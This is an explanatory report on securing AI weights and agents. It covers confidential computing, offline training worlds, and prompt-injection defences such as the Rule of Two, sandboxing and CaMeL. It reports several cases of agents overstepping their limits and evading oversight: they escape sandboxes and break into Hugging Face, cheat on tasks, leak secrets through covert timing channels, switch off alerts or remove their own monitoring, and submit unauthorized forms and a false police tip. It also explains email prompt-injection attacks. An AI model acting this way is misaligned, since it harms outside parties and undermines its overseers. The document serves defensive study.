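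The detector raised an alarm in every simulated attack by a thief without the seed on four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It did worse against a thief who knew the seed and changed only tokens that were nearly tied. It caught every such attack that leaked 0.026 bits per token on one model with 32 billion parameters, but none within 250 answers on another model of similar size, even at 0.030 bits per token. The thief's changes were harder to detect on the second model because honest copies of it produce more mismatches.

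At 0.030 bits per token, a thief who controls the whole service would need about 20 months to send out 2 TB. But one server writing 1,000 tokens a second could leak Millen's 512-bit key in 17 seconds, so a developer should keep passwords and keys off the machines that run the model. Those machines still have to receive customers' prompts, which are also small enough to leak quickly.

Warr, who works at Anthropic, helped write both papers, and the company has started to use the idea. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic cryptographically, which exposed one very rare, harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't published how much data a thief could still hide.

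Verification requires the gateway to log prompts until the check is over, which is a problem for customers who want the developer to keep no record of them. A developer could delete the logs within hours, but then it could not use them to investigate a leak it discovered a month later.

### Protecting weights from whoever runs the machine

Checking the answers does nothing about a technician at a cloud company who copies the weights straight out of a machine's memory. Many developers rent their computers, so they need some protection from the owner. Confidential computing provides it by keeping a program's memory encrypted or closed to everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It also gives the developer proof of which software is running, called attestation. A typical start-up goes like this:

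1. The developer stores the weights on the rented machine in encrypted form.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's key server compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software and, if they match, sends the key to the weights.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected memory, where the cloud company's staff can't read them.

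This protection reduced performance by a few percent in most tests. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8% loss in throughput (the amount of text processed per second) on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The loss shrank when the chip handled longer requests or more of them at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. Encrypting the traffic in and out of the chip takes time, which matters less when the chip does more computing per transfer.

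In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of only 1 to 3% on the still newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30 to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the low figure, though they also published the high one. A company that needs 1,000 chips without protection would need about 53 more at a 5% loss and about 540 more at 35%. Average throughput also may not show problems at busy times. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the larger of two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

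Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. A customer whose request exploits a flaw in the approved program can gain access to the protected memory and read the weights there. The server hijackings in the previous examples could therefore happen on confidential hardware too, so the developer still needs egress limits and output checks. The developer must also trust the chip's manufacturer. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the technology was new on AI chips, that the versions for ordinary processors had contained vulnerabilities, and that nobody should expect the new ones to be flawless.

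### Computing on encrypted data

Confidential hardware has to decrypt data before computing on it, but with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the server computes on the data while it is still encrypted. A customer encrypts a prompt, the server runs the model on it and returns an encrypted answer, and only the customer can read either. A bug in the server's software can't reveal the prompt, because the server doesn't have the key.

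FHE is far too slow for an ordinary service, even with a small model. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B, whose weights are less than a hundredth the size of the 2 TB in the earlier examples. At that rate, a 300-token answer could take about eight hours. Processing the prompt is also slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about six minutes to run a 128-token input through the same model on one H100, compared with nearly 28 minutes for an earlier method.

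These methods are improving quickly. On ordinary processors, Yu and colleagues' method was 67 times as fast as the earlier one. But adding chips doesn't always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that another system ran more slowly on eight chips than on four because the links between chips couldn't carry the encrypted data fast enough.

Even a fast version of FHE wouldn't stop anyone from stealing an AI company's model, because these systems encrypt the customer's text while the server normally still holds the weights in readable form. FHE could suit a hospital that doesn't trust the company and can wait until the next morning for a short answer about a patient.

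### What "air gap" means for an AI service

Some people would rather disconnect the weights altogether, but OpenAI objected in 2024 that "'airgap' is an underspecified term" and that it plays down the compromises involved when a service is inherently connected. Somebody also has to have access to the machines to manage them. The company preferred an approach it called flexible network isolation, in which AI systems can work without internet access and engineers design the management network to similar standards. It accepted that this wouldn't fit internet-facing tools, but thought it might suit the most sensitive work.

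Shirey's glossary defines "air gap" precisely enough. OpenAI's objection is more convincing as a complaint that people who ask for an air gap seldom say who should be inside it. A model on the developer's closed network is useful to its researchers, as under the SL5 Standard, but earns nothing from outside customers. If the customers are also inside the boundary, they can use the model without an internet connection.

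Anthropic's view of isolation has changed several times. In its 2025 report, it said that air-gapped networks for the weights might eventually be necessary and described egress limits as a step towards them. In May 2026, after early discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototype environments and was running its usual workloads in them to see how much they reduced productivity. It gave less attention to matching physical security, so the prototypes are a better test of how inconvenient isolation is than of how well it protects the weights. The company planned to run models for answering questions in isolated environments soon, but had published no figures for the lost productivity.

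### Models on disconnected networks

Governments already use AI models on networks closed to the public. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Claude Gov, a group of models with extra training for national security work, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user must have at least a Secret clearance and work from an accredited network. Officials there can ask about classified documents that they could not enter into a public chatbot.

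A model on a disconnected network can't search the live web. The customer can give it a local collection of documents to search instead, but it will answer questions about last night's news poorly unless staff have imported the morning's reports.

Updates also arrive less often. Carrying 2 TB in on a drive is easy, but the customer has to test and approve a new model before using it. In February 2026, the most capable Claude Gov model was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while commercial customers already had Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Opus 4.6. Isolation may not be the main reason for this delay, since Anthropic also has to do extra training on these models.

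The third loss is the developer's monitoring. Anthropic said that it didn't monitor how people used Claude Gov. According to the August commentary, it was moving towards keeping data from its most capable models on its commercial service for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By looking across requests, it had caught several people using stolen accounts against their owners. On a closed network, only the customer can look for such patterns. Claude Gov also refuses fewer requests on national security subjects, so the agency relies more on vetting its users and keeping its own logs.

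This arrangement keeps the customer's questions and documents on the customer's own network, where they are safer than on the developer's servers. But the weights have left the developer's defences, and the developer can no longer see whether anyone is copying them. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules require outside hosts to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. The developer can inspect these controls before delivery, but afterwards it relies largely on the host's reports.

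The weights are probably safer in a top-secret facility than in a private company's server room. The facility has guards, vetted staff and decades of practice against foreign spies, while Anthropic admits that its ASL-3 protections don't cover determined states. But every extra site that holds a copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights.

Confidential computing can reduce this conflict, because the customer can run the model without being able to read the weights. On a disconnected network, though, the chip can't contact the developer's key server, so the developer has to install one inside the network. The developer could issue keys that expire after a month, to limit how long the customer can use the model without permission. A courier would then have to bring in a new key every month, and the model would stop working if the key arrived late. An intelligence agency might not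 accept that risk during a crisis, and the developer would have to choose between trusting the agency with a permanent key and offering it an older model whose theft would matter less.

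## Training and testing AI agents without the live internet

A finished model can answer questions on a disconnected network, but a model that is still learning to use the web needs web pages to practise on. OpenAI let some of its models practise with live internet access until 2026. In the summer of that year, agents escaped from test environments that were supposed to be closed and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then built a stored copy of the web for its models to use instead.

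### Why agents had outside access

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning (RL). The agent attempts a task, a program called a grader scores the result, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, members of the ChatGPT agent team explain that they give the model tools without telling it when to use each one. They only need to grade the outcome, so OpenAI can train agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines (simulated computers) at once.

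An agent trained this way can learn only what its environment lets it try. If it has never used a search engine or encountered a broken web form, it has to guess how to handle one. Coding agents also need to install packages. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI considers an internet connection useful for teaching models to browse and use the web, but also thinks it could let a misaligned agent affect outside systems.

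OpenAI's anonymous security engineer pointed out that the environments change constantly because thousands of researchers build and alter them. If 2,000 researchers each changed one environment a week, and one change in 1,000 accidentally left a path to the internet, two new paths would appear every week. Each might exist on thousands of virtual machines. An outer barrier that researchers can't alter would block these paths, unless something inside the barrier has its own way through it.

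### The package server

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company switched off internet access in its sandboxes for some tasks but still let agents install software from a package server that it ran. The server was connected to the internet so that it could download the packages. In July 2026, agents got out through that connection and broke into Hugging Face.

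It took OpenAI a long time to notice:

- On 26 May, an agent in a training run reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw signs of this within days, but the people who handled the next warning didn't know how serious it was.
- On 5 July, after the package server had failed under the agents' activity, OpenAI opened a security incident. It rebuilt the server and restarted its tests.
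- By 8 July, agents had regained internet access, and by 12 July they had broken into several groups of Hugging Face's servers.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm, and a day later the company connected the activity to Hugging Face.

The alarm came 54 days after the first unauthorized connection and three days after the victim's announcement.

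The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and they lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. Many agents looked for answers elsewhere when they got stuck. OpenAI now trains models to report an impossible task and stop, which should make agents less likely to attack a barrier but doesn't strengthen the barrier.

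OpenAI's package server fetched new packages from outside while agents inside were using it, so the agents' activity could cause traffic beyond the boundary. A safer design would have a separate machine download an approved collection of packages and pass it through a one-way gateway to a server that agents can read but not change. Agents would lose access to any package missing from the collection. If 2% of 100,000 training tasks needed a missing package, 2,000 tasks would fail, but staff could add the packages overnight and run those tasks again. This delay matters much less in training than in ordinary use because no customer is waiting for the result.

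### What the tighter rules cost

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the incident the company stopped running its most advanced models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

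OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI later said the pause "did not halt all research", since some work resumed under stronger controls. Safety and alignment research moved into the new environments first.

OpenAI paused training only partly to close the path that the agents had used. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety, and that it denied reacting to Hugging Face specifically. The company also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules, so it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

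Monitoring uses computing power continuously. OpenAI puts the amount at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing power used to run the models, and says the figure varies greatly between workloads. At that rate, a company with 120 chips would run agents on about 100 and use the other 20 to monitor them, losing a sixth of its capacity. Training as a whole loses a smaller share, because part of its computing goes into adjusting the weights. Even so, a year of monitoring may use more capacity than was lost in the two-week pause, which took up about 4% of the year.

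OpenAI tries to limit the expense by checking in stages. Inexpensive detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, and more expensive AI investigators examine only what the detectors flag. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't say how much money or progress it lost, so outsiders can list what it stopped but can't calculate the total loss.

The monitoring might have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI hadn't been running its monitors on those tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. The system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when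 it ran the replay, so the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### The second escape

On 20 September, a model in training got out of an environment that was meant to have no internet access. It used a misconfigured name-lookup service to reach a public chatbot.

This time OpenAI noticed quickly but was slow to act. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer picked it up three minutes later. The model still carried on for almost two and a half hours, until someone stopped it manually. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, responders should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

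An automatic stop would be faster. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommended one in guidelines for RL training on 29 September. False alarms would interrupt honest work, and one a day, with a half-hour check, would take about 2% of a run's time. That delay seems minor compared with another escape, but it would grow quickly if the detectors were less accurate.

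OpenAI abandoned the training of the model that had escaped and paused its other frontier training for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October.

### An offline world and its barriers

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had removed live internet access from the training of all its frontier models and built "an offline world for them to use instead". ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the statement. The offline world includes an internal search index, copies of web pages and a message board, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet*. Agents still have browsers and coding tools, and can talk to other agents that OpenAI has approved.

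Researchers still run their experiments remotely, because the boundary limits what the models can reach and leaves the staff outside. OpenAI therefore did not have to move its research teams into data centres, which Adler had feared would be necessary.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers that separate the models from the internet. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut off the whole cluster. In the post, published on 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that the ban on live access still applied. It also warned against relying on sandboxing alone and said that it now monitors every internal use of its frontier models with tools.

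During the pause, OpenAI had tested the barriers by having its best hacking models attack them. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* says the test used hundreds of billions of tokens. At RAND's 2024 price of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost at most $1.5 million, about 2% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. OpenAI's newest models may cost more to run, but a thorough test still looks affordable for a large developer.

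The test agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while evading the monitors. This result does not rule out routes that were harder to use or that the monitors would have detected. The agents also discovered previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape virtual machines. OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences and help fix widely used open-source programs.

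Agents on separate machines also exchanged test secrets through the timing of the processor's memory, although they had no network connection or shared file. Lampson described this kind of covert channel in 1973. Giving each agent its own processor would remove the channel, but many processors would sit idle while agents waited. OpenAI updated its monitoring to detect the signals.

According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get past the barriers but warns that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. Models get stronger as they train, so a barrier that holds early in a run may fail later. Under its September guidelines, OpenAI tests the barriers throughout a run by having saved versions of the model attack them. The company has reserved computing power for these tests and considers the results when deciding whether to start or continue a run.

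### Anthropic's limits on live access

Anthropic had cut off its internal evaluations two weeks earlier, after a series of discoveries about its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing old transcripts, found that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards in an outside partner's misconfigured environment, and had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

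Stopping and repairing the tests took people away from other work. Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training. The company moved whole teams to security, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents on ordinary websites and extended its restrictions to all internal evaluations. In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Like a block-list, such instructions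 don't cover actions that nobody thought to list. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later.

Anthropic considers the harm from these website incidents minimal. It has added tools that detect and block unsafe web use, and The Tribune reports in *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* that these tools stopped every reported case in a test. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the test doesn't show how many others the tools would miss. The company is keeping live access off until it establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

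In the meantime, it has moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. Public evaluations let outsiders compare models from different companies, but a score from a private offline version may not be comparable with a competitor's score on the live one.

### What a stored web keeps and loses

A stored page is a record of what a website sent on one visit. It is nearly as good as the original for reading and has some advantages for training. Every attempt at a task uses the same page, so differences in the score come from the agent, and the grader's answer key stays correct. Stored pages also spare other people's websites a lot of traffic. If 200,000 virtual machines each opened a page every ten seconds, they would request 20,000 pages a second.

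The developer also decides what goes into the collection. In July, some of OpenAI's agents found the research paper and code for the test they were taking. The developer can leave such material out of a stored web, which makes cheating harder.

The obvious weakness of a stored copy is that it goes out of date. OpenAI offers a similar offline search to organizations that use ChatGPT, and warns that pages may be missing, incomplete or older than the live version. It doesn't promise to refresh any particular page by a certain time. The training collection is separate and may be better or worse, but any stored copy has these problems to some degree.

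Old web pages are less of a problem for training an agent than for using one. An agent can learn to find a train in last year's timetable if the grader uses the same timetable, although a passenger would need the current one. Old pages are a bigger problem when the agent is learning to judge whether information is current, or to notice that a story has changed since the morning.

Logins, purchases and other interactive features need more than stored pages. For example, a flight-search site that covers 50 airports has 2,450 possible routes (50 × 49). Over 300 days, these give 735,000 different results pages, not counting changes to the number of passengers. Storing them all would be wasteful, so a developer would write a program that generates the results, which amounts to building an imitation website.

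| Task | With stored pages | With an imitation site | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an article | Works | Not needed | Later news and corrections |
| Logging in | Shows the form only | Works with invented accounts | Security checks by real companies |
| Buying something | Stops at payment | Works with invented money | Real stock, refused cards and refunds |
| Searching for flights | Works only for stored searches | Works within the program's rules | Live prices and unexpected faults |

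An imitation website lets an agent make mistakes that would be unacceptable on a real site. If the agent buys 400 refrigerators or deletes an account, the developer resets the program. But someone has to build and maintain each imitation, and it contains only the behaviour its builders thought of. Real sites log people out halfway through an order, move their buttons and reject valid addresses. Builders can add faults like these once they know about them.

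Small differences between sites can lead an agent to make mistakes. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A developer whose imitation sites all ended with a confirmation page could teach an agent to make this mistake. Varying the last step from site to site would be an easy remedy.

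Giving an agent both imitation websites and live internet access is riskier than giving it either alone. An unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. If the model had been offline, the task would have failed and the failure would have been logged.

### What offline tests can miss

An offline test overstates an agent's ability if the stored pages always load and never change, because the agent then avoids difficulties it would face in real use. The score will be too low if a page the agent needs is missing. The developer can guard against missing pages by having a person complete each task offline first. This would also remove impossible tasks, the kind on which OpenAI's agents were most inclined to cheat.

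A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. An offline world contains clues, such as news that stops on a certain date or a shop that accepts every card. OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track whether models detect tests, and to set a level of detection that blocks further progress.

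Tests of hacking ability are also less realistic on a closed network. The network can hold copies of real software, so testers can see whether a model finds flaws in it. It's harder to reproduce defenders who notice an intrusion and respond, or a password that someone left on a public page. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the company's Claude Mythos 5 model internet access during a cybersecurity test, and that the model took a series of unauthorized actions. The test showed how the model behaved on the live internet, but it created risks for people who had not agreed to take part.

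OpenAI's attacks on its own barriers lie between these approaches. The agents face a large, complicated system that nobody designed as an exercise, and the owner has agreed to the attack. They can show abilities that a set of dummy targets would not bring out. But they don't meet the variety of systems and defences found on the internet, so a model that fails to break out might still succeed against a hospital with older software.

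Some of these gaps will appear only when a model leaves the research stage. At OpenAI, employees then use it for practical work before customers get it. They will discover faults, such as handling a certain kind of login badly or giving up when a page is slow, and can report them. Developers can then add the conditions that caused them to the offline world for the next model. This is slower than training on live sites, but far fewer agents use the internet at once, and monitors cover all those that have tools.

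### The links that remain

OpenAI's training clusters still aren't completely isolated. TechCentral.ie reports that the company considers total isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing depends on outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July, OpenAI reduced these links but kept some for logs, measurements and logins. The company's test agents then found flaws in almost all of these services, and the flaws gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since repaired the software, tightened the network rules and told the suppliers.

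Such services deserve the strictest design because thousands of sandboxes share them. If one agent finds a usable flaw in a service, every other sandbox connected to it is exposed. The risk also grows with the number of services. If each of five services had an independent 10% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. Removing two services would lower that chance to 27%.

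Each service exchanges something different, so each can have its own kind of link:

- Logs only need to travel outwards, which suits a one-way gateway. OpenAI recommends storage that allows each record to be written once and never changed.
- Measurements such as a score or the length of a run are a few numbers in a fixed format, which suits a guard.
- Logins can't use a one-way gateway, but a separate login server inside the boundary can handle them, or the machine that starts a sandbox can log in on its behalf, so that the agent never holds a password.

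Logs contain text that the agent wrote, so any program or AI model that reads them outside the sandbox must treat that text as hostile. Agents also shouldn't be able to change the logging settings. Clubic describes two incidents in early October during ordinary programming work at OpenAI. One agent switched off alerts to the security team, and another removed its own monitoring module. OpenAI concluded that both had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. Neither agent could have disabled a monitor that ran outside its sandbox.

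The stored web is also a shared service, since every agent sends it searches and reads its replies. If it fetched missing pages from the internet on request, it would have the same weakness as the package server. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to attack the web cache in tests, along with every other service a model can access.

### Does training need the live internet?

OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the internet, though it considers a connection useful for teaching web skills. Both can be true, because an agent may learn well enough offline and still learn better online. The company intends to keep the ban until better safeguards justify wider access, which suggests that it expects some benefit from going back online.

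The size of the loss is unknown. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* repeats TechCrunch's observation that nobody yet knows how training on a stored web compares with free use of the real one. OpenAI has a commercial interest in reassuring customers that its models haven't become worse. But it applied the rule to its most valuable models, which it probably wouldn't have done if it expected them to decline much.

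A developer could measure the difference on a small model too weak to do much damage. It would train one copy on the stored web and another on live sites, using the same number of attempts, and then test both on live sites that neither was trained on. Testing both offline would favour the copy trained on the stored web.

The test would have to be fairly large. If the copy trained offline completed 62% of 200 live tasks and the other completed 70%, the margin of error on that eight-point gap would be about nine points, so chance alone could explain it. With 1,000 tasks for each copy, the margin would shrink to about four points and the same gap would be convincing.

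Even then, the answer might not apply to a frontier model, which may need fewer examples to cope with an unfamiliar site, or may be better at exploiting the artificial features of a stored one. The developer would learn more by separating the results by type of task. If the copy trained offline did just as well at reading and searching but worse at bookings and payments, the developer could improve its imitation shops without connecting the agent to the live internet.

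## Giving deployed AI agents useful access inside limits

An agent in training loses little when it can't open a web page, because it can repeat the exercise the next day. But a deployed agent works for someone who needs the result, and it often has to read current messages and live websites to produce it. Its developer therefore has to leave some connections open and limit what an attacker can do through them.

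For example, an email assistant reads messages from anyone who writes to its user, searches the user's private files, and sends mail. Each ability is useful, but together they let a stranger steal the files by sending an email.

### How an email can control the assistant

A language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one sequence of tokens. It may follow instructions from anywhere in that sequence, and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow only the user's. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read.

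The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives an example of an attack this combination makes possible, in which an email tells an AI assistant that its owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The attacker could use those messages to take over the owner's other accounts, and the deletion would hide the theft.

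Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Willison writes that the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route stolen data could leave by. These fixes don't protect users who combine tools from different suppliers, because no supplier can see what the others' tools make possible.

Some companies sell filters that look for hostile instructions, and often claim they stop 95% of attacks. Willison considers 95% a failing grade in security. If an attacker sends 20 differently worded emails and the filter's mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. An attacker who can buy the same filter can also test the wording against it in advance.

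### Removing one ability

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) opens with a similar assistant called Email-Bot. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the rule's wording. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
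- It changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" covers actions such as deleting a file or placing an order. Meta's rule therefore covers a hostile email that makes an assistant erase the inbox. Willison's trifecta doesn't cover that attack because it concerns only data theft.

The user of the email assistant loses something different depending on which ability the developer removes:

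| Ability removed | What the assistant can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted messages | Search files and write to people | Summaries of outside mail, and replies to it |
| Seeing private data | Answer general questions sent to a public address | Answers that depend on files or earlier mail |
| Sending and changing things | Summarize messages and draft replies | Automatic replies, filing and bookings |

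For many people, automatic sending is the easiest feature to give up. Checking 40 drafted replies a day for ten seconds each takes less than seven minutes. But the developer has to do more than remove the "send" function. Willison points out that an agent can also leak data by loading an image from the web or showing a link for the user to click, since the address of the image or link can contain stolen text.

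Removing untrusted messages completely is harder. An assistant limited to colleagues' mail will still read a stranger's text when a colleague forwards it.

The diagram that Conffab reproduces labels any combination of two properties "safe", which is too strong. An assistant with no private data can still send insults in its company's name if it reads strangers' messages and can write to customers. If an owner splits a job so that one session summarizes strangers' mail and another uses the summary while working with private files, the summary may also carry an attacker's instructions into the second session.

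Some jobs need all three properties. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports that Meta wants agents doing these jobs to work under supervision, for example with a person approving their actions.

### A sandbox that reduced interruptions

People pay less attention to approval requests when they see a lot of them. Someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, though that rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless.

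Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents sandboxing as a way to make the agent more secure and more autonomous. The programmer decides in advance which folders the commands may use and which sites they may contact. The operating system enforces these limits on the commands and any programs they start. Claude Code then needs to ask for permission only when a command requires something outside the limits.

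In Anthropic's internal testing, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. A programmer who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16 and, at 15 seconds each, would spend 4 minutes on them instead of 25. The programmer would also have more reason to read the remaining prompts, since each concerns something unusual.

Isolation made the agent more useful here because it replaced a safeguard that kept interrupting people. A sandboxed agent would still be more restricted than one that never asked for permission. The 84% figure measures only interruptions, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how many tasks failed inside it.

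The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent with free network access could send out any source code it can read. If it had free access to files, it could change a script that runs outside the sandbox when the computer starts.

Anthropic has also reduced interruptions with auto mode, which approves safer actions automatically. Willison reports that it became the default for Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026. Auto mode is a probabilistic defence, and Anthropic accepts that any such defence will miss some dangerous actions. A sandbox limits the damage from the actions that auto mode misses.

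### Gaps in an allow-list

Sandboxes have failed too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at trust boundaries and through outgoing connections it had permitted. A permitted connection can leak data even when the allow-list works as written. For instance, an agent allowed to contact a code-hosting site can upload its user's files to an attacker's account there.

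*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lets an owner specify which pages an agent may request and whether it may only read them or also send data. To apply these rules to encrypted web traffic, the sandbox has to decrypt it, as some industrial firewalls do.

Sandlock can also change the limits during a task. A coding agent needs the network to install packages, but usually not to test the program. The sandbox can cut off the network when the tests begin, before they can run any hostile code in the packages. It can also hold back the agent's file changes until the user has seen them, so the agent can edit freely and the user decides once at the end.

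Passwords and keys need separate treatment. The cloud version of Claude Code keeps them outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to upload code, a separate program checks which part of the project the upload would change, then adds the credentials. Such checks matter because a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent is allowed to take, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains.

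A sandbox with an allow-list helps the email assistant less than it helps a coding agent. The assistant has to contact a mail server, which will deliver a message to anyone. The developer needs a way to control which data goes into a message and who receives it.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, provides that control. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models: a planner, which chooses the actions and never receives untrusted text, and a reader, which processes that text but has no tools.

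Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it like this:

1. The planner sees the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the reader for Bob's address and sends the reminder.
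2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email without showing it to the planner.
3. The reader looks for Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, and so from an untrusted source.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

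Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages. The attack fails because the planner never reads the instruction and its program has no forwarding step. A cleverer attacker might get the reader to return the attacker's address as Bob's. Under Willison's original proposal, the reminder would then have gone to the attacker. CaMeL's record of where the address came from, together with the policy, is meant to prevent this.

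The division can also protect privacy. Reading a message is easier than planning a task, so a small model on the user's own computer could do the reading. The company that runs the larger planning model would then see the user's request but not the mail.

But somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If they are too strict, the assistant keeps asking its user to approve new correspondents, and the user may begin to approve everything.

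### How many tasks survive CaMeL

AgentDojo is a widely used test of such defences. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, and 35 goals for an attacker who plants text in the material the agent reads. Researchers measure the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it (benign utility) and the share of attacks that reach their goal (attack success rate).

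*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. CaMeL reduced the success rate against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

That doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, while a real attacker can study a model and adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large tests with adaptive attackers found some successful attacks on every frontier model tested. CaMeL's main advantage for a strong model is that it makes some attacks impossible, however well the attacker words them.

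One of the two reasons CaMeL makes agents less useful in ordinary tasks is that the planner must write its program before it has seen any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect with all policies switched off, on a separate set of 112 professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, probably because better models are better at guessing what a plan will need.

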